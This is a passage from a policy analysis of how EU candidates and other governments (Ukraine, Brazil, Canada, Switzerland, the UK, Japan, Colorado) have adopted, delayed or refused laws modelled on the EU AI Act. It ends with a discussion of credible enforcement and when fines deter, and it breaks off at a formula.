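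Political resistance should matter less. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that in the earlier enlargement, governments' fear of losing power impeded democratic reforms but not usually regulatory ones. Few governments will lose power over requirements to document recruitment software. Candidates are therefore likely to pass AI laws late, after the EU has explicitly asked for them, and with little resistance.

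### Ukraine's two stages

In October 2023, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation published a roadmap that put off an AI law for two to three years so that companies could adapt first, according to Newsio's *Ukraine rolls out AI regulation roadmap* (2023). A white paper followed in June 2024.

Ukraine's white paper on AI divides regulation into a voluntary stage and a binding one (Vitek, 2025, *Reviewing Ukraine's Whitepaper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). In the voluntary stage, the state offers training, legal advice, a method for assessing effects on human rights, and a regulatory sandbox for selected projects. Companies can sign codes of conduct and label their own products with information about training data, privacy and possible bias. In the binding stage, Ukraine would gradually copy the AI Act into its own law. The plan excludes military AI, an important exception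 in a country at war.

Ukraine had several reasons for waiting. The state has little money or staff to spare, so it needs companies to do much of the work. It also wants to keep its technology firms competitive and give companies and agencies time to prepare. Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026), in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, add uncertainty about the EU's own text, which cannot have been a reason in the original plan. They wrote in March, four months before the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

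The voluntary stage did produce the country's first organisation for the ethical use of AI, which Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe and Uklon helped found, according to The Public's *Ukraine is drafting a specific law on artificial intelligence*. Officials also took part in Council of Europe workshops on human rights assessments. In October 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced on its *AI regulation* page that the country had joined the European AI Board, where national authorities coordinate their work on the Act. Ukraine is presumably an observer, since the Act reserves membership for EU countries. But companies that join an ethics body are rarely the ones people most need protection from, and some of these four probably have to follow EU rules for their European customers anyway.

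Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* reports that in March 2026 the Commission gave Ukraine its conditions for all negotiating clusters (groups of negotiating chapters), including alignment of its AI legislation with European standards. The government's national programme for adopting EU law, which the European Parliament (2026) dates to 1 April, provides for a separate AI law. In June the ministry declared the self-regulation stage more or less complete. A working group under a parliamentary committee had held its first meeting by 20 June, according to Sud.ua's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026), and dev.ua reports that the group was to write the law during 2026.

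This order of events seems to fit the external incentives model, but Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation had already planned to develop "Ukrainian law analogous to the AI Act" between 2023 and 2026. The EU's condition may have turned that plan into an obligation, though the dates do not show whether it sped anything up.

Ukraine's AI law was still being drafted, according to the latest public reports. In September, *Development of the AI Ecosystem and Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (IT Ukraine Association, 2026) described the ministry and the industry as discussing policy priorities, which suggests that the government had no finished text. Parliament is probably the next obstacle. *Ukraine aims to finish EU talks by 2028* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the Commission supports this aim but ties it to reforms that parliament keeps delaying. *Курс на 2028-й рік* (24 Канал, 2026) reports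 that the Commission recognised progress in digitalisation but found the overall pace too slow for 2028, and wants faster reform of the courts and of anti-corruption policy. An AI law will have to compete with these reforms for parliamentary time, and the reforms should probably take priority.

The credibility of EU membership as a reward depends partly on politics within the EU. KSE Institute's *EU Accession Tracker* (2026) credits a change of government in Hungary and a willing Cypriot presidency of the Council with improving Ukraine's prospects. It also warns that France could elect an anti-EU president in 2027 and that enlargement must compete with a dispute over the EU's next budget. *EU enlargement* (Lippert, von Ondarza and Seebass, 2026) notes that Ukraine is asking to join as early as 2027, while the Commission and candidate governments think the first new members could enter from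 2028.

Even if talks end in 2028, the existing members must still ratify the treaty, so Ukraine would probably join after the high-risk duties have started in the EU. The full Act would then apply from Ukraine's first day of membership unless the treaty allowed more time. A national law would let companies and officials practise before then.

### Moldova, Albania and Serbia

The Commission's reports of November 2026 show that the other candidates differ sharply in their progress towards accession. The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026) summarises them country by country. The reports assess accession as a whole, so a country can do well without an AI law. Il Sole 24 Ore reported the target dates below after the previous year's package, and the last column applies Krivokapić and Muftić's advice to the AI Act.

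| Country | Accession talks in November 2026 | Own target for ending talks | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | All clusters open; four chapters nearly ready to close | End of 2027 | Stand-by act, and build the authorities now |
| Moldova | Four clusters opened in a year; conditions met for the rest | 2028 | Adopt the most urgent parts, prepare the rest |
| Ukraine | Four clusters opened in a year; conditions met for the rest | 2028 | Adopt the most urgent parts, prepare the rest |
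| Serbia | No substantive progress in a year | No date given | Adopt what is useful at home |

Moldova and Ukraine have the same formal score, but Europa Press' *Moldavia toma ventaja sobre Ucrania en los planes de Bruselas* (2026) reports that Moldova has moved ahead in the Commission's plans. Krivokapić and Muftić place both among countries with fast political progress and weak institutions. They worry that pure stand-by laws would leave such countries exposed to disinformation and foreign interference in elections during the wait. For AI, this would be a reason to introduce the duty to mark artificial images and video before less urgent rules, such as those for AI in lifts.

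Albania has a better case for a stand-by act. If it finishes accession talks on time at the end of 2027 and ratification takes two years, a full Albanian copy of the AI Act that took effect in early 2028 would apply for about two years before the EU's text replaced it, which is barely enough time for the first serious inspection. Montenegro has even less reason to write a copy. It has provisionally closed 21 negotiating chapters and may close the rest by the end of 2026, and work on its accession treaty is well under way.

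Serbia is the clearest case of a country whose reward, EU membership, is in doubt. In its 2025 report the Commission called Serbia "moderately prepared" in digital matters and told it to align further with several EU digital laws, including the AI Act, according to EUpravo zato's *2025 Enlargement Package in Brussels*. Digital policy belongs to cluster 3 of the accession talks, on competitiveness. Although the Commission has held since 2021 that Serbia meets the conditions for opening that cluster (BTA, *Brussels Presents Assessment Reports on EU Enlargement Countries*), the talks have not moved in the five years since.

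The EU has reasons for withholding membership from Serbia. The Commission reports that Serbia rarely aligns with EU foreign policy, and it had earlier complained about the courts and freedom of expression. From the EU's side, the threat is working as intended. But officials in Serbia's digital ministry could do everything the EU asks of them and still go unrewarded, because the reward depends on other ministries. The October 2026 election makes the outlook harder to judge. An opposition movement, the Student List, won it, and The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026) appeared alongside reports that the new government may put accession to a referendum. It is now unclear whether Serbia wants to join, as well as whether the EU wants to admit it.

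Turkey is a counterexample. Its accession talks have been at a standstill since 2018, yet the sponsors of its 2024 bill copied the figures for the AI Act's fines almost exactly. Membership cannot have been much of an incentive. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that governments without a credible offer of membership sometimes adopted EU rules because they had studied them or found them persuasive. Trade or convenience could also explain the Turkish bill.

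### Norway is late too

Norwegian companies already benefit from being in the single market, and Norway has strong institutions. If incentives and capacity were all that mattered, it would have been among the first countries to adopt the AI Act.

Norway's government published a draft law on 30 June 2025 that would bring the EU's AI Act into Norwegian law. Simonsen Vogt Wiig's *Norway's new AI Act* describes the plan, under which the communications authority, Nkom, would coordinate supervision and the law would take effect in summer 2026. The law did not take effect then, and *The EU AI Act*, which the law firm BAHR wrote after the EU's transparency duties began in August 2026, describes Norway's implementation as under way but behind schedule. The consultation had drawn close to 150 responses, and the EU and the three non-EU countries in the EEA still had to add the Act to the EEA agreement.

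Some responses asked for more than the agreement requires. Norway's data protection authority wants the government to adopt the whole AI Act, including the parts that EEA rules do not cover, and to ban remote biometric identification nationally, according to MLex's *Norway's DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025). The uncovered parts are most likely those on police and border control, because the EEA mainly concerns the single market. If Norway left them out, people could have less protection when police use AI cameras than when recruiters use AI software.

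Others think Norway is moving too fast. Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus* reports fears that AI companies will leave the country. But leaving probably wouldn't free them from the AI Act if they still sold in Europe. BAHR notes that the transparency duties already affect Norwegian asset managers whose AI output is used in the EU. Norway's delay in applying the Act mainly spares companies that serve only Norwegians, and it leaves those Norwegians without the Act's protection.

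### What a candidate gains and loses by going early

The best argument for legislating before accession is that it gives authorities practice. An authority that has read a few hundred technical files will do better on accession day than one that has just opened. The last big enlargement offers some evidence for this. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected compliance with EU law to slip once the new members had gained the reward of membership, but most of them had a better record on single-market rules than the older members, with Poland the main exception. Those that had built stronger administrations for applying EU law before joining also tended to do better afterwards. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier concede that this goes against their model.

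An early law also protects people in the meantime, which matters most where accession is far away. Ukraine's ministry also expects the law to help Ukrainian developers enter foreign markets, dev.ua reports. It would help by getting companies used to EU concepts and documents, but until accession, a Ukrainian copy of the EU law would give them no more access to the EU market than a Colombian copy would give Colombian companies.

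The main risk is that the EU changes the text, a decision on which candidates have no vote. If a candidate had enacted a faithful copy in 2025, with the original dates, its makers of CV-screening software would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026. That is sixteen months before their competitors in the EU, and the European standards that should explain how to comply would not have been available. The EU published its postponement nine days before that date. To avoid the earlier deadline, the candidate's parliament would have had to rush through its own amendment or guess months earlier what the EU would decide.

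The risk varies across the Act. A candidate that had copied only the bans would have had just one to add in 2026, while one that had copied the high-risk duties would have had to rewrite its dates and its rules for machinery. This suggests that countries that don't want to wait should start with the bans, then add the duties to inform, then a properly staffed authority, and finally the high-risk duties. Parliament could pass the high-risk duties now and let the government set their start date by decree once the EU's own date is firm, but a minister who dislikes the rules could then postpone them indefinitely.

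Krivokapić and Muftić raise a different worry, that governments may use alignment as cover for clauses the EU never asked for. Voters and journalists may not check a bill presented as complying with EU law. They would like a mechanism to monitor candidates' alignment with EU digital law and warn early when a draft departs from it. For the AI Act, the Commission could start by publishing guidance on what it wants candidates to adopt before they join.

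## Why have some governments delayed, dropped or refused such a law?

Countries that want to join the EU can postpone an AI law but can't avoid one, while other governments are free to refuse. Brazil's lower house has had an EU-style bill since March 2025 without voting on it, and Canada's parliament never finished work on its own bill. Switzerland, the UK and Japan chose other approaches. In the United States, Colorado passed a law that lawyers compared to the EU's, then postponed it. Four causes recur in these cases: lobbying at home, elections, fear of losing investment, and pressure from abroad, mostly from Washington.

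### Brazil's bill

Brazilian senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, based on a draft by a commission of jurists. The bill follows the structure of the AI Act. It bans some uses as an "excessive risk", lists high-risk uses in Article 14, and places duties on companies that develop or deploy high-risk systems. According to Brasil de Fato (2024), a system's tier depends on an assessment of its effects on human life and fundamental rights. Fines could reach 50 million reais (about €8 million) per breach, or 2% of a group's turnover in Brazil.

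Brazil's bill goes further than the EU's AI Act on individual rights. People affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. A job applicant ranked last by a CV-screening tool, for example, could use all three rights against the employer. The AI Act gives that applicant a right to an explanation but leaves most of the rest to data protection law. Brazil's drafters therefore avoided part of the problem that Almada and Radu described, where a country copies the EU's product safety rules without the rights that accompany them.

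The bill would also make AI developers pay the owners of copyrighted works they use (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). The AI Act requires no such payments. This provision won the bill support from artists and publishers, but it also gave the largest AI companies a financial reason to oppose it, in addition to the cost of compliance.

### What the Senate removed, and what the Chamber has done since

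The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. Senators had proposed almost 200 amendments, and the party groups had to reach an agreement before the committee approved the text in a symbolic vote, which doesn't record how each member voted.

As part of the deal, the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed two provisions on the integrity of information at the opposition's request, Brasil de Fato reports. One would have required regulators to consider possible harm to free expression or the democratic process when deciding whether a system was high-risk. A critic of the deal said the removals diluted the bill, but conceded that they might have little effect because the integrity of information remained among its general principles. Another senator proposed taking some systems used in the administration of justice off the high-risk list, according to the Senado Federal's record of amendments.

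A commentary in Brasil de Fato described two subtler ways to weaken the bill: widening the exceptions so that strong duties would apply to very few systems, and stopping regulators from adding new systems to the high-risk tier. The second may matter more in the long run, because nobody in 2024 could foresee every dangerous use of AI in 2030.

The Senate sent the text to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. A special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September that year, summarised by the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, then had to write a report proposing a text for the deputies to vote on.

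He was still writing it in June 2026, when the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an early vote. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta gave three reasons: the report wasn't ready, other bills were blocking the agenda, and he wanted to talk to the Senate first. If the deputies amend the bill, it goes back to the senators, who decide whether to keep the changes, so agreeing in advance would save time.

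In July, Brazil's Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Companies still had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI in election campaigns. In August the committee had still not issued its report, as Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) notes. By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

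The runoff took place on 25 October, and the bill was still stalled on 23 November. Only the Senate has passed a version of it.

### Why the Chamber has not voted

Motta gives procedural reasons, but Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, describes a "big tech caucus" of deputies who work to delay the AI bill and a bill on competition in digital markets. In his account, the companies want to postpone the votes for as long as possible. Once they can't, he expects them to try to strip the bills of substance and leave the difficult subjects to later regulations.

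Leitão writes an opinion column, and he attributes the discovery of this caucus to the government, which wants both bills passed. He also gives more detail on the competition bill than on the AI bill. He reports that industry associations sent deputies letters asking them not to vote on the competition bill, and that the deputy Nikolas Ferreira celebrated on video when it came off the agenda. For the AI bill, he mentions the companies' strategy but no comparable letters or meetings.

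Ten days after the column appeared, Motta celebrated the Chamber's approval of the competition bill (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). If there is a caucus, it could delay that bill but not stop it. The approved text expressly forbids interference with content moderation or free speech, which answered the opponents' main public argument. The AI bill is harder to settle this way because its opponents object to different things, including the high-risk list, the copyright payments and the general cost.

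Criticism also comes from outside the large technology companies. Sérgio Branco, who directs a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, told a congressional council in August that transparency about training data was essential. He also warned against requirements that would discourage companies from developing models in Brazil. An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that a bill meant to make the law predictable could do the opposite if it passed unchanged.

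The same newspaper notes that the government has also sent Congress a companion bill to create the national system of AI regulators. The second bill was probably needed because, under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose bills that create executive bodies. The Chamber therefore has to coordinate two bills and satisfy both the Senate and the presidency.

Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, reports that Ribeiro wanted Congress to give priority to incentives for data centres but refused to put them in the AI bill. The bill may have lost votes as a result. South Korea's parliament, by contrast, combined promotion and regulation in one law, so members who cared mostly about industry had a reason to vote for the duties as well.

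The bill will remain pending when the new Congress takes office in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules for dropping unfinished bills exempt those from the Senate.

### Canada's bill left too much for later

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether their measures worked, and publish a plain description of each system. For the most serious offences, a company could have faced a fine of up to C$25 million or 5% of its global revenue, whichever was higher.

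The bill didn't specify which systems were high-impact. The government would have set the criteria later, by regulation, so members of parliament couldn't know when voting whether the bill would cover hiring software. In late 2023, more than a year after the bill reached parliament, the minister responded to the criticism by proposing amendments that listed seven classes of use, including employment, health care and the courts.

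The Canadian bill left open which companies it would cover and how they would comply, so companies could not estimate their costs and rights groups could not tell whom it would protect. Every law of this kind leaves some details for later. Vietnam's leaves the list of high-risk systems to the Prime Minister, and the EU's relies on standards that are mostly still missing, so companies don't yet know how to comply. But they can at least find out from the AI Act whether they are covered.

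Critics also objected that the industry minister, whose job includes promoting Canadian AI companies, would enforce the law with help from a commissioner in the same ministry. The bill did not cover federal government institutions, though the 2019 directive already governed many of their automated decisions. Rights groups asked the government to withdraw the bill and start again, while some prominent AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, urged parliament to pass it quickly and improve it later.

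The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and parliament's session ended. Mark Carney's government could have reintroduced it after the April election but chose not to. Evan Solomon, whom Carney appointed as Canada's first minister for AI, said he wanted to put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. By the end of 2025 the government had promised new privacy legislation and appointed a task force to advise on a national AI strategy, but had not proposed another general AI law.

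The election explains why the Canadian bill died when it did, but not why nobody revived it. South Korea's first AI bill also lapsed, but the next parliament soon passed a new one. Canada's bill had few committed defenders left, and the new government had different priorities.

### Switzerland, the UK and Japan

In February 2025, the Swiss government, the Federal Council, announced that Switzerland would ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and change its own laws where the treaty required it, sector by sector if possible. It would limit rules for all sectors to matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The Federal Council said it aimed to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights and increase public trust in AI. It asked for a draft law ready for consultation by the end of 2026.

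A Swiss copy of the AI Act would mainly affect companies that sell only in Switzerland. It would help Swiss exporters no more than a Colombian copy would help Colombian exporters. Yet Switzerland should have been a likely imitator by Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning about trade, because it is surrounded by EU members and Liechtenstein.

In a March 2023 white paper, the UK government proposed that, instead of a new AI law, existing regulators such as those for medicines, financial services and data protection would apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. The government worried that rigid new legislation would hold back innovation and soon be out of date. It also argued that it is better to have regulators judge the risks of AI in industries they already know than to define those risks in a general law.

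This approach is easy to start and avoids having to define a high-risk tier, but it leaves gaps where no regulator is clearly responsible. In recruitment, for example, British equality and data protection laws apply to a CV-screening tool, but no regulator supervises recruitment software as such, and the vendor does not have to prepare an EU-style technical file for inspection.

The UK's Labour government, elected in 2024, promised binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, which would have been much narrower than the AI Act. It had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Press reports from early 2025 attributed the delay partly to ministers' wish to align with the new Trump administration.

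Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but its purpose is to promote research and use. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and has no high-risk tier or fines. The government can investigate cases where AI has infringed people's rights and advise the companies involved. Companies are expected to cooperate. Officials argued that Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI, that many people there were anxious about it, and that existing laws could deal with most harms.

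Japan's government is relying on companies to follow official advice without the threat of a fine. This may work fairly well with large Japanese companies that deal with the ministries regularly, but a small foreign developer with no office in Japan seems to have less reason to follow it.

### Colorado

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI law in May 2024 but told legislators he had reservations. Like the EU's Act, the law defined high-risk systems by their use and divided duties between developers and deployers. It covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about such things as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Deployers would have to assess a system's impact, tell people when it was used, and let people it had harmed appeal.

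The law's central duty was to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, while the EU's AI Act also covers safety and other fundamental rights. It had no general list of banned practices and required no conformity assessment before sale. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it.

The law was due to start on 1 February 2026. Technology companies and investors said it would drive start-ups out of the state, and Polis himself asked for changes. In August 2025 legislators tried to rewrite it in a special session, but the talks broke down over how to divide liability between developers and deployers. They agreed only on a new start date, 30 June 2026. At the end of 2025 that date still stood, and supporters and opponents expected legislators to try again to rewrite the law before then.

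In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. The order criticised Colorado's law by name, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. It also required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Legislators had already postponed Colorado's law, so the order cannot explain the first delay.

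### Which causes mattered most

The table rates how strong the evidence is that each cause contributed to the outcome. A weak rating means the evidence is thin or indirect, but the cause may still have contributed.

| Place | Lobbying at home | Electoral timing | Fear of losing investment | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Moderate | Strong for July to October 2026 | Moderate | Weak for the AI bill |
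| Canada | Moderate | Strong for the lapse | Strong for the decision not to revive it | Weak |
| Switzerland | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| UK | Weak | Weak | Strong | Moderate for the delayed bill on powerful models |
| Japan | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Colorado | Strong | Weak | Strong | Moderate, from the federal government |

Elections delay bills more often than they defeat them. Risk-tiered laws are especially vulnerable because they take so long to pass. Canada's bill was before parliament for two and a half years, and Brazil's has been in Congress for three and a half. Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which passed their laws in late 2025, do not have competitive elections that could interrupt a bill. In a democracy, a government that wants such a law would be wise to introduce it early in its term and include the list of high-risk uses in the first draft.

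Fear of losing investment is the most widely stated reason, but governments have offered little evidence that a risk-tiered law drives investment away. As in Norway, a company that moved abroad would still have to follow the law if it kept its customers in the country. It might decide not to offer a product in Brazil, or to train its models elsewhere if training in Brazil meant paying for copyright. Those would be real losses, but they would come from particular provisions and are not a reason to reject risk tiers in general. The fear is more reasonable in Colorado, where a start-up can avoid the law by moving to another state and giving up only its Colorado customers.

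Lobbying is harder to measure, since companies rarely publish what they ask of legislators. It seems to work best when the legislation already has problems. The vague definitions in Canada's bill and the dispute over liability in Colorado gave opponents objections that many supporters shared.

### US pressure: what is documented and what is inferred

In July 2026 the United States announced 25% tariffs on certain Brazilian goods (CBS News, *U.S. to impose 25% tariffs on Brazilian imports over unfair trade practices*). It acted under Section 301 of its Trade Act, which allows retaliation against foreign practices it finds unfair. The tariffs were due to take effect on 22 July, with exemptions for coffee, beef and some orange products. According to Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026), they followed a year-long investigation and came five months after the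 US Supreme Court struck down earlier tariffs of 50%.

*US finalizes tariff hike on Brazilian imports, exempts notable products* (Ward, 2026) reports that the investigation covered digital trade and electronic payments, deforestation, corruption, intellectual property, tariffs and access to the ethanol market. The list doesn't name AI. "Digital trade" could include an AI law, but it could equally refer to Brazil's social media rules or other digital policies.

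US trade pressure is more clearly linked to Brazil's competition bill than to its AI bill. Mann (2026), in *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote*, described the pressure as growing while the competition bill awaited its vote. Leitão comes closest to linking the pressure to AI. He writes that twenty Republican members of Congress asked the White House to make "the Brazilian bill" a priority in all trade talks with Brazil. His column discusses both bills, mostly the competition bill, and does not specify which one they meant.

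American AI companies have good reasons to dislike Brazil's AI bill, so their government may well have raised it in private, but this is an inference. The Chamber passed the competition bill while the tariffs were in place, so it is hard to argue that fear of Washington alone is holding up the AI bill.

Some governments have also accepted limits on their digital rules in general in trade deals with the United States. In October 2025 Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes on American companies. In November South Korea promised that its rules on digital services, including online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. Neither promise forbids a risk-tiered AI law, because such a law normally applies to domestic and foreign companies alike.

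But a promise not to discriminate could affect the details of an AI law. Washington could argue that South Korea's computing threshold for very large models discriminates against American companies in practice, even though the rule doesn't mention nationality. South Korea still let its AI law take effect in January 2026, two months after making the promise.

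## What makes a borrowed AI law credible?

South Korea's AI law took effect on schedule in January 2026, but the government had already promised not to fine anyone under it for at least a year. A law can be in force while the companies it binds have little reason to expect enforcement. Borrowed laws are especially prone to this because a parliament can adopt a foreign text in a few months, but it takes years to train inspectors, judges and lawyers who understand it.

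Economists call the underlying difficulty a problem of credible commitment. A government can easily promise to punish offenders when it passes a law, but punishing them later may mean taking a popular product off the market or fining a company that ministers have spent years courting for investment. Companies that expect the government to hesitate won't comply, and the regulator then faces hundreds of offenders, which makes it even less likely to act.

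A government can make its promise more believable by limiting its own freedom to back out. It might set up a regulator that ministers cannot overrule, give individuals a right to sue, or fix a start date that only parliament can change. But a government that copied the law to improve its own reputation has little reason to accept such limits, because it gets most of the benefit as soon as the law passes.

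### Institutions that look right

In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) call reforms that change only appearances "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless animals that protect themselves by looking like dangerous ones. Agencies copy the structures and policies of successful states, and the resemblance hides their failure to do the work. This can go on for a long time because outsiders reward it. A donor can easily see that an agency exists, but has trouble seeing whether it performs. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock call the result a capability trap, in which a state's abilities stagnate or even decline while it keeps receiving money and praise for its reforms.

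Sincere reforms can fail too, when a new organisation is given overly complex tasks too soon and breaks down, which Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. The failure then discredits the reform among the people whose support it needed.

Critics of policy copying don't object to all of it, since a good vaccine works everywhere. Some parts of an AI law transfer about as well, such as a template for a technical file or the format of a public register. Deciding whether a bank properly tested its credit-scoring tool for bias is harder to transfer, because it takes judgement and an official who is willing to tell a powerful company that it has failed.

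However, the theory is hard to apply to a young institution, because in its first year a genuine regulator that is still hiring looks much like one set up for show.

### The transplant effect

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, tested statistically whether the way a country receives foreign law affects how well its legal institutions work. Of the 49 countries they studied, ten were "origins", such as France and England, which had developed their formal legal systems largely by themselves. The other 39 were "transplants", which had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

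They then classified each transplant as receptive or unreceptive. A transplant was receptive if the country had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan qualified because its drafters compared foreign models, moved from French to German law, and left room for local custom. Colombia did not qualify because it had copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, and the few changes it made showed little understanding of what the rules did. In all, 11 transplants were receptive and 28 were not.

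To measure how well legal institutions worked, Berkowitz and colleagues combined five survey ratings from 1980 to 1995 into one index. The ratings covered court efficiency, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that contracts would be broken or property seized. They regressed this index on the type of transplant, legal family (such as English or French) and OECD membership.

Unreceptive transplants scored about 70% of a standard deviation lower than origins, other things being equal, while receptive transplants did about as well as origins. Countries that took their law from the French family also scored lower, by 48% of a standard deviation. The worst combination was an unreceptive transplant of French law outside the OECD, as in Peru.

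The finding does not prove that careful adaptation causes good institutions, because countries that could adapt foreign law carefully in the 1880s may already have been better governed. The transplant effect is also hard to separate from OECD membership, since only 4 of the 28 unreceptive transplants were members, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries. And the study concerns whole legal systems, while an AI law is a single statute that a country adds to its existing system.

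Berkowitz and colleagues sensibly suggest borrowing from a country with a similar legal heritage, or spending heavily on legal information and training before adopting the law. By that standard, Turkey's 2024 bill was a poor start, because its drafters kept the EU's fines and changed the currency. South Korea's law looks much better, since its drafters reworked nearly everything. But the index measures how well institutions apply the law, not how strict it is, so a thoroughly adapted law can work smoothly while requiring very little of anyone.

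### When does a fine deter?

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authority catches and fines it, F is the size of the fine and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a software company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion sells a credit-scoring tool to banks in the EU and South Korea, and would save €600,000 a year in each place by skipping the work that the law requires for such tools. The EU's maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so this company could be fined up to €30 million. A 2% chance of the maximum fine each year would cancel out the saving in the EU. Authorities rarely impose the maximum, though, and if the usual fine were a tenth of it, the chance would have to be 20%.

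South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, which Cooley converts to about $21,000 (roughly €18,000). Even if the ministry fined the company that amount every year, the company would still save money, because it would take 34 such fines a year to outweigh the saving.

| Company and place | Gain from breaking the rules | Fine | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vendor in the EU, maximum fine | €600,000 | €30 million | 2% |
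| Large vendor in the EU, a tenth of the maximum | €600,000 | €3 million | 20% |
| Small vendor in the EU, maximum fine | €600,000 | €150,000 | No chance is high enough |
| Large vendor in South Korea, maximum fine | €600,000 | €18,000 | No chance is high enough |

INNOQ's *Article 99* notes that the EU limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. The small vendor in the table has a turnover of €5 million, so its maximum fine is €150,000. The EU's fines are therefore much less frightening for a start-up than for a multinational, even though a start-up's hiring tool can do just as much harm to the people it rejects.

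Small companies stand to lose more from being shut out of the market than from a fine. If the vendor earns €2 million a year in Europe and an authority orders it to withdraw its product for a year, it loses €2.15 million, including the fine. A 28% chance of that loss is enough to deter it. A government that copies the EU's law should therefore take at least as much care over the power to withdraw products as over the headline fine.

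The Korean fine is even weaker than the calculation suggests, because it doesn't directly punish a breach of the high-impact duties. According to Cooley, it applies to companies that fail to tell users about AI, fail to appoint a required local representative, refuse an inspection or disobey a corrective order. A company that never wrote a risk management plan could therefore avoid a fine by writing one when the ministry ordered it to.

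The other borrowers do not seem to rely on large fines either.

| Place | Fines for breaching high-risk duties | Other consequences | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information | Withdrawal or recall | December 2027 for listed uses |
| South Korea | Up to 30 million won, for disobeying an order | Suspension of a service that threatens safety | January 2026, without fines for at least a year |
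| Vietnam | Left to separate rules | Suspension; compensation from the deployer | March 2026; September 2027 for tools already in use |
| Kazakhstan | Minor for medium and large companies | Damages under the civil code | January 2026 |

The description of the Kazakh fines comes from *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, by two lawyers in the country, Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026). They expect banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to worry more about their reputations. Victims can sue for damages, but under current Kazakh law they would find it practically impossible to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault for what a machine-learning system did. They also may not know whom to sue, because the statute doesn't define developers, distributors or integrators.

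The formula leaves out reasons to comply other than fines, such as a bank's fear of bad publicity or a vendor's wish to sell to government agencies. Some companies may therefore comply even when the fine is small, but the law then depends on companies having such reasons.

### South Korea's first year

*South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the grace period covers fact-finding investigations as well as fines. The government also set up a support desk to help companies comply. The ministry can still order a company to correct a breach or suspend a dangerous service, but it will seldom learn enough to use these powers if it isn't investigating. The grace period runs until at least 22 January 2027, so the law's first ten months could hardly have produced an enforcement record.

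*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, by the privacy lawyer Min, examined the draft decree of September 2025. Min argued that the government had neutralised the law by delaying its consequences with a grace period and keeping its scope narrow. The government itself compared the grace period to a regulatory moratorium in its documents, and the ministry could have added new areas to the high-impact list but chose not to. Min expected meaningful oversight of AI to come from South Korea's data protection law, which has an established authority behind it.

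The case for giving guidance before fines is better than Min allows. The formula above assumes that a company which complies will not pay. If nobody is sure what the law requires, a regulator will sometimes fine companies that tried to follow it, and compliance becomes less worthwhile. What matters is how much a company lowers its chance of a fine by complying:

(p − r) × F > G

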